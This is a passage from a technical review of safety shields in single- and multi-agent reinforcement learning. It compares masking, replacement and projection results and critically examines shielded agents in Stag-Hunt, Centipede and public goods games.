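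The remedy is to take the maximum only over the permitted actions, as Krasowski and colleagues do when they combine masking with deep Q-learning. The convergence proof for Chatterji and Acar's shielded Q-learning makes the same restriction, although their printed loss takes the maximum over all actions. A soft shield with ratings above zero never completely cuts off data about an action, but it can make that data scarce. If an agent is equally likely to choose either of two actions, and the shield rates them 0.01 and 1, the agent will on average try the first only once for every 100 times it tries the second.

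### Masking, replacement and projection compared

Krasowski and colleagues tested the three methods on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilising a quadrotor that moves only in a vertical plane and is subject to random disturbances. They used deep Q-learning, PPO with discrete actions, PPO with continuous actions, and two off-policy algorithms for continuous actions, TD3 and SAC. Each setting had ten training runs, of 60,000 steps each for the pendulum and 200,000 for the quadrotor. All the shields used the same set of safe states, and none allowed a violation.

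On the pendulum, most versions ended with almost the same reward. The quadrotor separated them more clearly. This table shows average rewards over 30 episodes after training, with the shields still active. Values closer to zero are better, and the brackets give the share of steps in which the shield changed the action. (The printed reward formula gives only positive values, so the results must use a shifted scale.)

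| Method and record | PPO, continuous | PPO, discrete | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacement, proposed action | −0.39 (23%) | −0.13 (2%) | −0.19 (12%) |
| Random replacement, proposed with penalty | −0.28 (10%) | −0.11 (0%) | −0.21 (13%) |
| Random replacement, executed action | −0.43 (86%) | −0.42 (82%) | −0.18 (7%) |
| Random replacement, both | −0.36 (41%) | −0.38 (32%) | −0.21 (6%) |
| Projection, proposed action | −0.31 (47%) | −0.34 (46%) | −0.25 (26%) |
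| Projection, proposed with penalty | −0.33 (44%) | −0.24 (2%) | −0.22 (26%) |
| Projection, executed action | −0.44 (68%) | −0.44 (74%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| Projection, both | −0.39 (57%) | −0.35 (16%) | −0.21 (28%) |
| Masking | −0.43 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| No shield | −0.86 | −0.11 | −0.90 |

Recording the executed action harmed PPO most and caused no similar problems for TD3. With discrete actions and random replacement, it raised PPO's intervention rate from 2 to 82 per cent and lowered the reward from −0.13 to −0.42. Even on the easy pendulum task, the reward for continuous PPO with projection fell from −0.06 to −1.14.

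Krasowski and colleagues conclude from the training curves that recording the executed action helps projection. The results after training support this only for the off-policy algorithms, which gained between 0.01 and 0.04, while the two versions of PPO lost 0.10 and 0.13. This fits their advice to use that record only with off-policy algorithms. They also recommend a penalty where possible. Even a constant penalty worked well, reducing interventions from 46 to 2 per cent with discrete PPO and projection. However, they warn that in other tasks a penalty might need careful tuning or lead the agent to exploit the reward.

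Random replacement did best on average in training, but no method did best with every algorithm. Masking did best with TD3, and projection beat random replacement with continuous PPO when both recorded the proposed action. The test also put masking at a disadvantage. For continuous actions, the researchers used a simple version that can represent the safe set only as a box centred in the full range of actions, so it may have excluded many safe actions. With projection, small rounding errors sometimes left the optimisation problem without a solution.

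The comparison between random replacement and a backup controller was just as inconclusive. When the algorithm recorded the proposed action, the backup did better than random replacement with continuous PPO (−0.27 against −0.39) and worse with discrete PPO (−0.34 against −0.13). Krasowski and colleagues also report that Ceusters and colleagues (2023) got better results with a backup in an energy-management task, and that Brosowsky and colleagues (2021) found masking slightly faster than projection for adaptive cruise control.

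The shielded agents earned more at the start of training and converged about as fast as the unshielded ones or faster. It is less clear how much they gained in the end. Discrete PPO without a shield had no violations after training and matched the best shielded version, while the three unshielded algorithms with continuous actions had violation rates of 94 to 96 per cent. But the paper singles out agents trained with a penalty as beating the average unshielded agent during training, which suggests that the gap was much smaller during training than after it.

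### Learning curves in MiniGrid

In the two grid tasks from the TempestPy paper, a shield can prevent early failures. On the slippery grid, the agent earned 1 for reaching the goal and lost 1 for slipping into lava. Pranger and Könighofer report that agents with either shield earned high rewards early in training. The unshielded agent also reached a reasonable reward, but it kept falling into the lava throughout training. Such failures can be easy to miss in the average reward, because an agent that reaches the goal nine times out of ten and falls in once still averages 0.8.

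In the second task, the agent's reward fell by 1 if the patrolling opponent caught it and by 0.01 at every step. The shielded agent quickly learned to reach the goal and kept avoiding the opponent. The unshielded agent never learned to avoid the opponent well, and its reward stayed low.

These learning curves are strong evidence that a correct shield can save an agent a lot of trial and error. But the comparison favours the shield, because its model matched the environment exactly, while the unshielded agent had to discover the same information through failure. All the shielded agents used masking, so the experiment did not test the bias that Pranger and Könighofer say can arise when a shield replaces actions after the agent has chosen them.

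### CartSafe

Chatterji and Acar tested their soft shields on one agent before using them with several. In CartSafe, the agent pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole. It earns 1 at each step if the pole is within 15 degrees of vertical and loses 1 otherwise. The cart is supposed to stay out of the left and right quarters of the screen. Training lasted 500 episodes of up to 200 steps. The number of random seeds is five in the text but three in the caption for the Q-learning results.

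The shield acts only once the cart is in a forbidden quarter. It then rates pushes towards the edge of the screen lower the further out the cart is. Just inside the forbidden quarter, an outward push is rated 0.5, so an agent that would otherwise push outwards half the time does so a third of the time. Nine-tenths of the way to the edge, the rating is 0.1 and the same agent pushes outwards 9 per cent of the time.

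Shielded PPO agents reached nearly perfect safety scores within 10 episodes, whereas the unshielded agent finished at about 0.88. The unshielded agent earned more reward, but its results varied more. Neither kind of agent seemed to have finished learning after 500 episodes, so the shield may have slowed learning, lowered the best reward the agent could reach, or both. Changing the weight of the safety penalty from 0.5 to 1 or 2 made no significant difference.

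The safety score measures the direction of the pushes, not the position of the cart. An agent that spent the whole episode just inside a forbidden quarter and pushed at random would score 0.75, while one that entered the quarter but always pushed back towards the centre would score 1. A nearly perfect score therefore doesn't mean the cart stayed out of the forbidden quarters, and a score of 0.88 is worse than it looks.

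The shield hardly changed the safety of the Q-learning agents, which generally scored above 0.9 with or without it. Besides the limits of the safety penalty described earlier, a simpler explanation for the ε-greedy agents is that the shield barely affects which actions they choose. Once exploration has declined, an agent picks its highest-valued action about 99 per cent of the time. If that action is an outward push with a rating of 0.5, the shield lowers its probability only to 98 per cent. In evaluation, the agents always picked their highest-valued action, so a shield with ratings above zero could not change their behaviour.

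This doesn't explain why the shield also made little difference to Q-learners that used softmax, although their high scores left little room for improvement. The ε-greedy agents earned about 100 per episode, more than any of the PPO agents. Agents can therefore get a high safety score in this task without giving up much reward, and the shielded PPO agents probably earned less because of how they learned.

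### What happens when the shield is removed

An agent can perform well behind a shield without learning to avoid danger. If the algorithm records only the proposed actions, without a penalty, the agent may keep proposing unsafe ones because the shield always corrects them. With masking, the agent gets no feedback on blocked actions, so its network may give them high scores because similar actions worked well elsewhere.

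The direct way to test whether a trained policy depends on its shield is to freeze the policy and run it from the same starting states with and without the shield. Krasowski and colleagues kept their shields active after training, so they didn't make this comparison, but their intervention rates provide indirect evidence. Discrete PPO agents that learned from the executed actions, with random safe actions replacing unsafe ones, needed correction in 82 per cent of steps, so they would almost certainly fail without the shield. When the agent learned from its proposed actions and received a penalty for unsafe ones, the rate was 0 per cent, and it would probably behave much the same without the shield in similar conditions.

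Even an agent with a low intervention rate can be dangerous over a long run if its shield is removed. If the agent proposes an unsafe action in 2 per cent of steps, and the steps are independent, it has a 98 per cent chance of proposing at least one in 200 steps. A rate that rounds to 0 per cent could be almost 0.5 per cent, which would make that chance up to 63 per cent. Shields also block some harmless actions, so not every blocked action would have caused an accident. But the formal guarantee holds only while the shield is in place, however well the agent has learned.

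### When the other agents are learning too

All the results in this section come from experiments with a single learning agent. The opponent in MiniGrid followed a fixed patrol route. Preventing early failures could help much more with several agents if any one of them can end the episode. In the earlier example, where each agent has a 10 per cent chance of a fatal mistake at each step, a team of four would survive 20 steps in only about one of every 4,600 episodes.

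Penalties for replaced actions become less reliable, though, because whether an action is unsafe can depend on another agent. Suppose a central shield at the doorway turns back one of the two robots at random whenever both try to enter, and that robot loses 1. If robot B tries to enter 90 per cent of the time, robot A loses 0.45 on average each time it tries. If robot B later learns to enter only 10 per cent of the time, robot A's average loss falls to 0.05. An off-policy learner may still be using old records in which robot A was penalised more often. Local shields with fixed masks avoid this problem, because robot A's mask doesn't depend on what robot B does at the same step.

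Faster learning by one agent can also make learning harder for another, because the second agent's surroundings then change more quickly. The multi-agent experiments in earlier sections mostly compared rewards after training, and shields raised rewards in some experiments and lowered them in others.

Removing the shields is also riskier in a team. An agent that trained with shielded partners has never encountered their unsafe actions. Even if its policy is safe with those partners, it may not have learned to avoid one that starts making mistakes.

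## Can a shield steer agents to the cooperative outcome of a coordination game?

Chatterji and Acar present shields as a way to do equilibrium selection, where the designer uses a shield to decide which of a game's several equilibria the agents reach. Chatterji and Acar tested this on repeated Stag-Hunt and on Centipede, where both agents do better if neither ends the game early. In both games, the shielded pairs earned far more than the unshielded ones. Whether the shields steered the agents depends on why the unshielded agents did badly and how much choice the shields left the others.

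### Why independent learners settle on Hare

If the partner plays Stag with probability q, the average advantage of Stag over Hare is 5q − 3, so Stag does better on average only if the partner plays it more than 60 per cent of the time. An untrained partner plays it about half the time.

A basic policy-gradient learner that plays Stag with probability p changes its score for Stag, relative to Hare, in proportion to

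p(1 − p) · (5q − 3).

The agent's own policy affects only the speed of the change, and the partner determines its direction. If two identical agents start at 50 per cent and take steps of size 1, their probability of Stag falls to 47, 43, 38, 32 and then 26 per cent. The drops get bigger as the probability falls.

Hare is risk dominant in this game and Stag is payoff dominant. *Evolutionary game theory and population dynamics* explains that in a symmetric game with two actions, the risk-dominant action is the one that earns more against a partner who plays each action half the time. An untrained network plays roughly this way, so learning starts in conditions that favour Hare.

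Risk dominance can also be understood through basins of attraction, the sets of starting points from which learning leads to each equilibrium. Peysakhovich and Lerer (2017), in *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones*, note that the risk-dominant equilibrium of a symmetric game has the larger basin. Suppose, as a simplification, that each agent changes its probability of playing Stag directly in proportion to Stag's advantage over Hare. A pair then ends at Stag if its two starting probabilities add up to more than 1.2, which happens 32 per cent of the time if both are uniformly random. Two untrained networks start with a total near 1.0, so they end at Hare.

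*Discovering Diverse Multi-Agent Strategic Behavior via Reward Randomization* (2021) proves a limit on how often policy gradient can find Stag from a random start. Let a be the reward for joint Stag, b for Hare against Stag, c for a lone Stag and d for joint Hare, and let ε = (a − b)/(d − c). The probability of reaching Stag is at most

(2ε + ε²) / (1 + 2ε + ε²),

which is the chance that the two starting probabilities are not both below the threshold. For Chatterji and Acar's payoffs, ε is 2/3 and the limit is 64 per cent, so it rules out little. It becomes much tighter when hunting alone is costly. The paper's own PPO tests used a = 4, b = 3 and d = 1 with ten seeds, and varied c. At c = −9, for instance, the limit would be 17 per cent. PPO rarely reached Stag in these tests, and reached it less often as c fell.

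### What the Stag-Hunt shields achieved

Chatterji and Acar trained pairs of PPO agents with the two shields described earlier, one that forbids Hare and one meant to hold the agents at the mixed equilibrium. They used five seeds per setting.

| Shield | Mean reward per game | Reward expected from the payoffs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2 if both always play Hare |
| Hare forbidden | 5.00 | 5 if both always play Stag |
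| Mixed equilibrium | 2.57 | 2.6 if both mix 60 to 40 |

The unshielded result is consistent with agents that had settled on Hare but still played Stag about once in 200 moves. A shield that rates Hare at zero leaves Stag as the only action, so even an untrained network would earn the shielded score of 5.00 from the first game.

The mixed shield is a more interesting test because it leaves both actions open, but it is also harder to enforce. If both agents play Stag 61 per cent of the time, Stag's expected payoff is higher by 0.05 and both have a reason to play it more. At 59 per cent, they have a reason to play it less. A shield that holds a pair at the mixture therefore has to keep correcting in both directions. Peysakhovich and Lerer leave mixed equilibria out of their analysis because learning pushes the players away from them.

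The printed formulas can't do this, because once an agent has 50 actions on record, which takes only two episodes, the shield's two sensor values become equal and the shield stops having any effect. After that, the agents should behave like ordinary PPO learners, which ended at Hare.

The agents probably did mix Stag and Hare, though the printed shield doesn't explain why. The mean reward of 2.6 isn't enough to show this, because it would be the same if one pair out of five had settled on Stag and the other four on Hare. But then only a fifth of the actions would be Stag. Chatterji and Acar cite both the rewards and the safety scores as evidence of a mixed strategy, and in this test the safety score is the share of Stag actions. If that share was near 60 per cent because three pairs had settled on Stag and two on Hare, the mean reward would have been 3.8.

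The software may clear the record of past actions after each episode. The two sensor values would then differ, but they would push the pair towards Hare rather than a mixture. The printed average divides by 50 however few actions are on record, so every episode would open with Stag rated 0.4 and Hare rated 0.6. Hare would keep the higher rating unless the agent had played Stag at least eleven more times than Hare within the episode.

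A likelier explanation is that the software treats too much Stag differently from too little. A working shield could rate Stag as unsafe only when the agent has played it more than 60 per cent of the time, and Hare only when the agent has played it more than 40 per cent of the time. Even then, reweighting would have little effect. If the network behind the shield always gave Stag a probability of 90 per cent, the agent would still play it about 87 per cent of the time, so most of the correction would have to come from the safety penalty.

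Chatterji and Acar have published their code, so anyone could check whether the two sensor values differ by logging them during a single run. Without that check, the result of 2.57 is weak evidence that a shield can hold learners at a mixed equilibrium.

### Centipede

In Centipede, two players take turns choosing whether to continue or stop, and a shared pot grows each time one continues. In Chatterji and Acar's version, the pot starts at 1 and grows by 2 each time. A player who stops gets half the pot plus 1, and the other gets half the pot minus 1. If nobody stops, they split the pot equally. Chatterji and Acar merged each pair of turns into one simultaneous round, with up to 50 rounds per game, and chose at random which agent counts as moving first. Their shield's only rule is that stopping is unsafe.

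For the policy-gradient agents, the mean training return was 42.35 without the shield and 100.50 with it. The higher figure follows from the rules of the game, since the pot is 201 after 100 Continue moves and half of that is 100.5. Chatterji and Acar expect shielded agents always to continue, because no other action is safe.

The unshielded figure is more informative, but it has at least two possible explanations. Two of the five pairs could have played to the end while the other three stopped early with about 3.6 each. Or all five pairs could have been close to full cooperation, with each agent continuing 98 per cent of the time, since a single Stop among 100 decisions ends the game. An earlier version of the paper supports something like the first explanation. It reports that unshielded PPO agents occasionally learned to continue through the whole game within 500 episodes, and that all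 of them would probably have done so with more training. If that is right, the shield usefully sped up learning but did not select the equilibrium, because the agents would have reached the same outcome without it.

The earlier version also describes the Q-learning agents, with three seeds per setting:

| Exploration | Without a shield | With the shield |
|---|---|---|
| ε-greedy | Pairs failed to get far | Pairs continued from the start |
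| Softmax | Slightly further, with high variance; some finished but most stopped early | Pairs continued from the start |

An ε-greedy agent begins by choosing almost at random. The game reaches the next round only if both agents continue, which happens 25 per cent of the time under random play. About four games in a million reach the tenth round, and fewer than one in 10³⁰ would last all 50. The agents therefore almost never receive the large rewards at the end.

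Chatterji and Acar add that stopping early gives a small but consistent reward, which discourages exploration. The payoffs suggest a slightly different explanation. Suppose the pot is p and an agent is deciding whether to stop now or to continue once and stop on its next turn. Stopping now earns p/2 + 1. Continuing earns p/2 if the partner stops and p/2 + 3 if the partner continues. If the partner continues with probability c, continuing earns p/2 + 3c on average, so it is better whenever c is above one-third, as it easily is when the partner plays at random.

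Random exploration hides the big rewards, but it doesn't make stopping the better choice. Stopping can become the better choice once a partner favours Stop. An ε-greedy partner that favours Stop continues only when it explores and happens to pick Continue, which has probability ε/2. At the decay rate given in the paper, this probability falls below one-third after about 145 exploration steps, and from then on the other agent does best by stopping too. Chance differences in the early Q-values could be enough to make the first agent favour Stop.

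### Is continuing an equilibrium too?

Chatterji and Acar describe stopping on the first move as the optimal strategy and the game's subgame-perfect equilibrium. An equilibrium is subgame perfect if, from any point in the game, no player could do better by changing strategy. The standard argument starts with the last player, who gains by stopping. The player before should therefore stop first, and so on back to the opening move.

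With these payoffs, the argument fails at its first step:

| Move | Pot | Player who stops gets | Other player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1.5 | −0.5 |
| 99 | 197 | 99.5 | 97.5 |
| 100 | 199 | 100.5 | 98.5 |
| Nobody stops | 201 | – | 100.5 each |

On move 100, the player gets 100.5 by either continuing or stopping. If that player continues, the player on move 99 prefers continuing (100.5) to stopping (99.5), and the same holds on every earlier move. Continuing throughout is therefore a subgame-perfect equilibrium, though a weak one, because the last player would do equally well by stopping. If the last player stops, each earlier player also prefers to stop, so the game ends on the first move. This outcome is also subgame perfect, but it gives the players 1.5 and −0.5 instead of 100.5 each.

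As printed, this Centipede is a coordination game like Stag-Hunt, and agents don't have to give up reward to follow the rule against stopping. The test would be harder if the pot grew by 1, because the shield would have to keep the agents cooperating even though one of them could gain by stopping. The last player would get 51 by stopping and 50.5 by continuing, and stopping immediately would be the only subgame-perfect outcome.

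### Selected or imposed?

One objection to calling this equilibrium selection is that removing Hare from Stag-Hunt leaves only one joint action, so the agents have nothing to select. The same technique could make one agent always play Stag and the other always play Hare. They would earn −1 and 3, and their actions would not form an equilibrium, yet each agent would have a perfect safety score under its own shield. The safety score is therefore not evidence that the agents learned to cooperate. The rise in reward from 1.99 to 5.00 is a real gain for the agents, but it comes from the designer's choice of which action to allow.

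There are two decent replies, one of them practical. Independent learners often miss the better equilibrium, as they did in the PPO tests where hunting alone was penalized, and a designer may already know which outcome is wanted. Someone building robots to lift heavy shelves in pairs, for example, has no reason to wait for them to learn joint lifting on their own.

The other reply is that imposing an equilibrium differs from imposing an arbitrary action. The shield has to get both agents to play Stag, but their own rewards should then keep them there, because neither gains by switching alone. "Selection" is therefore a fair word for what the shield does if the designer can later remove it.

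The dispute can therefore be tested by switching the shields off after training and letting the agents continue learning. The shield that forbids Hare would probably fail this test. It leaves only one action, so the policy network learns nothing while the shield is on. Without it, the pair would start again with a near 50 per cent chance of choosing each action and drift to Hare.

A soft shield could pass the test. If it rates Stag at 1 and Hare at h, an untrained agent plays Stag with probability 1/(1 + h), which is above 60 per cent for any h below 2/3. With h = 0.5, both agents play Stag 67 per cent of the time, so Stag's expected reward is 3.0 and Hare's is 2.67. The reward then favours Stag, and the designer could remove the shield once the networks had learned to play it. Both actions would stay available throughout. Neither of Chatterji and Acar's Stag-Hunt shields works this way,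 so this prediction is based only on the payoffs, but it would be easy to test and the experiment would demonstrate their claim much better.

### Other ways to reach the better equilibrium

Several other methods are meant to steer agents towards Stag without forbidding Hare. Some change the rewards during training. Reward randomization, for example, trains agents in versions of the game with altered payoffs. If a lone hunter in Chatterji and Acar's game earned 1 instead of losing 1, Stag would have a higher expected payoff than Hare against any partner who played Stag more than a third of the time. Untrained agents would then drift towards Stag, and would have no reason to switch to Hare when the original payoffs returned.

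Peysakhovich and Lerer's prosocial agents value their partners' rewards as well as their own. In Chatterji and Acar's game, an agent that maximised the pair's total reward would prefer Stag whenever its partner played it more than 20 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a selfish agent. Untrained pairs play Stag well over 20 per cent of the time.

*Emergent Prosociality in Multi-Agent Games Through Gifting* (2021) studies agents that can give rewards to one another. Its versions of Stag-Hunt are riskier than the one used to test the shields. Joint hunting earns 2, foraging earns 1, and hunting alone earns −2, −6 or −10. Hunting therefore has a higher expected reward than foraging only if the partner hunts more than 75, 88 or 92 per cent of the time. A soft shield would have to rate foraging below 0.09, which is close to a ban, to get untrained agents past the highest threshold.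 Soft shields are thus best at selecting the cooperative outcome when the risk of hunting alone is modest.

The learning rule can also decide the outcome. *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) runs 100 trials of a two-stage Stag-Hunt with different seeds. Under log-linear learning, where agents mostly choose the best response to current play but sometimes make mistakes, the pairs increasingly settled on Hare, as the paper's theory predicts for the case where mistakes become very rare. The theory predicts Stag for a different rule that Marden and colleagues designed to find outcomes that are better for everybody.

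Which equilibrium agents reach can also depend on whether they choose their partners. *A Dynamic Model of Social Network Formation* cites a result by Kandori, Mailath and Rob that, when the pattern of interaction is fixed and players make rare random mistakes, only the risk-dominant equilibrium of a two-player coordination game survives in the long run. In the paper's own model, players also learn whom to visit, and stag hunters end up visiting other stag hunters. The population can then coordinate on either equilibrium, depending partly on how fast players change strategy.

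These methods don't need a rule that names the right action, but they need control over the rewards, the learning algorithm or how partners are matched. A designer who can only add a layer between a finished learner and its environment may not control any of these. Chatterji and Acar compared their Stag-Hunt shields only with plain PPO, so their results don't show whether a shield does better or worse than these methods.

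Steering agents to Stag also makes them vulnerable to unreliable partners, which average reward in a well-matched pair doesn't measure. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2026) trained agents with different levels of risk aversion on a dynamic Stag-Hunt. The least risk-averse agents settled on Stag and earned team returns near 60, while the most risk-averse settled on Hare and earned about 20. Adding noise to the partner's behaviour sharply reduced the Stag players' returns but barely changed the Hare players'. In Chatterji and Acar's game, a partner who plays Stag only 30 per cent of the time makes Stag worth 0.8 and Hare worth 2.3. An unshielded learner could switch to Hare, but an agent whose shield forbids Hare has to keep playing Stag.

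## What happens in social dilemmas and when only some agents are shielded?

In Stag-Hunt, an agent has no reason to abandon Stag once its partner plays it. In a social dilemma, each agent earns more by refusing to cooperate, whatever the others do, yet all of them are worse off if everyone refuses than if everyone cooperates. A shield can still make agents cooperate in such a game, but as long as it is in place, it keeps each agent from the choice that would earn it more. If only some agents have shields, the others can benefit from the shielded agents' cooperation without cooperating themselves.

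### When contributing pays

In the public goods game, n players hold c coins each and either contribute them to a common pot or keep them. The pot grows by a factor f, the multiplier, and all the players split it equally, including those who kept their coins. If K players contribute, the payoffs are

contributor: f · K · c / n

non-contributor: c + f · K · c / n.

Contributing costs a player c coins and raises its own share of the pot by f · c / n, so the player gains only if f is greater than n. If everyone contributes, each player ends up with f · c coins instead of c, which is better whenever f is above 1. When f is between 1 and n, each player does best by refusing, although they would all earn more if they all contributed.

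With five players, one coin each and f = 1.5, every contributed coin returns 0.3 to each player:

| Contributors | Each contributor earns | Each other player earns | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 0.3 | 1.3 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 0.6 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1.9 | 1.3 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| 5 | 1.5 | – | 1.5 |

If shields force two of the five agents to contribute, those two earn 0.6 each, less than the 1 they would earn if nobody contributed, while the three unshielded agents earn 1.6 each. Shielded agents earn more than 1 only when at least four agents are shielded. With exactly four, the unshielded agent still earns almost twice as much as each of the others.

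An unshielded agent loses 0.7 by contributing, no matter how many others contribute, so shielding the others never gives it a reason to contribute. In Stag-Hunt, by contrast, one agent committed to Stag changes its partner's best reply to Stag, because the partner then earns 5 from Stag and 3 from Hare.

The multiplier can also make contributing bad for everyone. At f = 0.5, if everyone contributes, each player ends up with half a coin instead of a whole one. A shield that always forces agents to contribute would then halve their payoff while giving them a perfect safety score.

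### A shield that follows the average multiplier

In *Think Smart, Act SMARL!*, an early version of their paper on probabilistic logic shields, Chatterji and Acar (2024) trained pairs of PPO agents on a game whose multiplier changes every round. Each agent had two coins and observed the current multiplier and its partner's previous action. The multiplier came from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 or 5, depending on the experiment. Training lasted 500 episodes of 25 games, with five seeds per setting.

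The shield keeps a running estimate of the mean multiplier. It treats refusing as unsafe if the estimate is at least 1, and contributing as unsafe otherwise. The shield is strictest when the current multiplier equals the estimated mean, which gives the unsafe action a rating of 0. The rating rises to 0.38 when the multiplier is half a standard deviation from the mean, and to 0.68 at one standard deviation.

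Chatterji and Acar describe this as guiding agents to the equilibrium of the average game. That is true when the mean multiplier is 0.5, 2.5 or 5, but not when it is 1.5. With two players and a multiplier of 1.5, a contributed coin returns only 0.75 to its owner, so the equilibrium is for both to refuse, but the shield pushes them to contribute. Chatterji and Acar also say that the rational strategy in this range is mixed, but refusing is always better for the individual, so a rational player would not randomise. The term "mixed-motive" means only that the players' interests partly conflict.

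The unshielded agents learned instead to contribute when the current multiplier was above 2 and refuse when it was below 1. The table shows what each approach should earn per game, calculated from the payoffs. A selfish pair contributes only when the multiplier exceeds 2, while the best joint policy is to contribute whenever it exceeds 1.

| Mean multiplier | Action the shield favours | Always taking that action | Selfish in every game | Best joint policy |
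|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | Refuse | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.40 |
| 1.5 | Contribute | 3.00 | 3.01 | 3.40 |
| 2.5 | Contribute | 5.00 | 4.78 | 5.06 |
| 5 | Contribute | 10.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 |

These values match the reported pattern. Shielded agents earned less than unshielded ones at a mean of 0.5 and at least as much at the other three means. Chatterji and Acar count the lower reward at 0.5 as a success because the agents obeyed the shield. This does show that the shield works as a constraint, but it also reduced both agents' rewards by stopping them from using the occasional high multiplier.

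The experiment is a weak test of cooperation in a dilemma. The agents face a dilemma only when the multiplier is between 1 and 2, which happens in just 38 per cent of games at a mean of 1.5. In the rest, their interests agree. The shield also happens to suit this setting, because it is strictest in that range and more lenient when the multiplier is so low that both agents benefit from refusing to cooperate. With a different mean, the shield would be strictest in a different range.

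### A soft shield has to outweigh the reward

In a dilemma, a soft shield faces constant pressure from the reward. Suppose that in the five-player game with f = 1.5, a shield rates contributing at 1 and refusing at 0.5. Let q be the probability that a shielded agent contributes. Apart from terms it can't influence, a plain policy-gradient learner with a safety penalty of weight α then maximises

−0.7q + α · log(0.5 + 0.5q).

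With α = 1, the maximum is at q = 0.43, so the agent would learn to contribute less than half the time. Without the penalty, q would fall towards zero as the network learned to compensate for the reweighting. Full contribution requires α to be at least 1.4, or 2.8 if each player has two coins, so a designer who doesn't know the stakes can't set α reliably. A hard shield avoids this problem, but the agent still bears the cost of contributing.

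Agents that have learned to contribute will start contributing less once the designer removes the shield and they train on their own rewards, whereas agents that have learned to play Stag will keep playing it.

Some learners, however, contribute in a dilemma even without a shield. In *Emergent Cooperation under Uncertain Incentive Alignment*, Orzan, Acar and colleagues (2024) trained ten agents who met in pairs to play public goods games with different multipliers. With a multiplier of 1.5, ordinary Q-learners learned not to contribute, but deep Q-learners contributed 78 per cent of the time. They suggest that the deep learners carried over behaviour from the larger range of games in which contributing was beneficial. A high contribution rate with a shield therefore shows little about the shield's effect unless the same algorithm is also trained on the same games without it.

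### Five players and zero to five shields

Chatterji and Acar also ran a five-player public goods game in which they varied the number of shielded agents from zero to five. They combined this with three degrees of parameter sharing: separate networks, a shared critic, or a shared critic and policy. The paper presents the results as charts and gives no numbers in the text.

The contribution rate of the unshielded agents alone is the relevant measure of whether cooperation spreads. Average cooperation across all five agents rises with the number of shielded agents, even if no unshielded agent changes its behaviour. If shielded agents always contribute and unshielded agents never do, the average is 40 per cent with two shielded agents and 60 per cent with three. Average reward is just as misleading, because at f = 1.5 it rises by 0.1 with each contributor while the contributors themselves may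 be losing money.

Based on the payoffs, the unshielded agents' contribution rate should not rise if the agents have separate networks, the multiplier is below 5, and the shielded agents contribute regardless of what the others do. If the unshielded agents contribute more when they share a policy, the shared training is the likely cause, since their incentives haven't changed.

### One shielded hunter

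Partial shielding is more promising in Markov Stag-Hunt, the grid game in which a joint catch gives each agent a reward of 10 and a failed solo attack carries a penalty of 2. Chatterji and Acar gave the strong shield to only one of two PPO agents and compared this pair with one in which neither agent had a shield. They used 500 training episodes and three seeds for each degree of sharing.

| Shared between the agents | Joint catches | Reward |
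|---|---|---|
| Nothing | More | Similar |
| Critic | More, with no major change from sharing nothing | Similar |
| Critic and policy | Far more | Much higher, but unstable and variable between runs |

Fully shielded pairs caught more stags and earned more than any of these. None of the partially shielded pairs seemed to have finished learning.

Without a shared policy, the extra catches brought little extra reward because failed solo attacks also increased. The strong shield can explain this increase, because it makes its agent attack as soon as both agents are next to the stag, whether or not the partner joins in. The shielded agent can therefore lose 2 points when its partner is only walking past the stag to reach a plant. If the partner picks one of its five moves at random, the attack succeeds one time in five and earns the shielded agent 0.4 points on average. The attack loses points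 on average if the partner joins in less than one time in six.

Chatterji and Acar conclude that one shield is enough to draw some cooperation from the unshielded agent. That agent does have an incentive to cooperate, since attacking beside a waiting hunter earns 10, compared with 2 for a plant. But joint catches would also increase if the partner had learned nothing. Two unshielded agents moving at random must happen to step onto the stag at the same moment, whereas a shielded hunter is ready whenever its partner comes near. Repeating the count with an untrained partner would distinguish between the two explanations.

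The later version of the paper extends the game to groups of two to five agents, again with some of them unshielded, and also reports these results as charts. Catches are harder to interpret in larger groups. Five agents form ten pairs while two form only one, so if a hunt still needs only two agents and the grid stays the same size, accidental joint catches become more common as the group grows. The shield also needs a new definition of when a partner is ready, because the printed program has a single sensor for "the other agent", which in a larger group could mean any of the others or all of them.

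### How many committed hunters does a group need?

*Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* is a useful comparison because its agents influence one another without sharing weights. In the two-player game, making one agent value its partner's reward promoted joint hunting almost as much as making both do so. The paper also proves that one sufficiently prosocial agent can make joint hunting the only outcome the pair's learning converges to.

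This result doesn't extend to every larger group. *Prosocial learning agents solve generalized Stag Hunts better than selfish ones* tested five players on two networks, where each player chose one action for all its neighbours. A prosocial agent at the centre of a star network could greatly improve the outcome, but on a fully connected network even many prosocial agents sometimes failed to help.

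With Chatterji and Acar's Stag-Hunt payoffs, an agent on a fully connected network of five does better by playing Stag if more than 60 per cent of its four neighbours play it. If one neighbour has a shield that forces Stag and the other three still choose at random, the expected share playing Stag is 62.5 per cent, just above the threshold. If the unshielded agents have already settled on Hare, three agents must be shielded before Stag becomes the best reply for the others. A designer who can shield only a few agents should therefore do so before the others start learning.

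The same paper's weak-link game is harder still. Five players each choose an effort from 0 to 5, and everyone's reward depends on the lowest effort in the group. A single agent that always chooses 5 incurs a penalty for its effort and gets nothing back if anyone else chooses 0. If four agents committed to high effort, high effort would be the fifth agent's best reply, provided that the reward exceeds the penalty. If only three committed, neither of the other two would have a reason to move first.

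### Changed incentives or shared weights

Cooperation can thus spread from shielded to unshielded agents in two ways. A shielded agent can change what its partner earns from each action, as a committed Stag player does. Or the agents can share a policy network, so that training one directly changes the other's behaviour.

In Markov Stag-Hunt, sharing the policy had by far the larger effect, and sharing only the critic made little difference. Chatterji and Acar suggest that results varied widely between runs because the shielded agent's updates pushed the shared network towards cooperation while the unshielded agent's pushed it towards less risk. They propose weighting the two agents' updates differently to balance safety against reward.

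It is unclear how the shielded agent's network learns to cooperate from its updates. The strong shield's ratings are all 0 or 1, so by the printed formulas its safety penalty has no effect and the updates don't directly lower the scores of blocked actions. Those scores could still change indirectly, because the scores of all actions depend on the same hidden layers, or the software may differ from the formulas.

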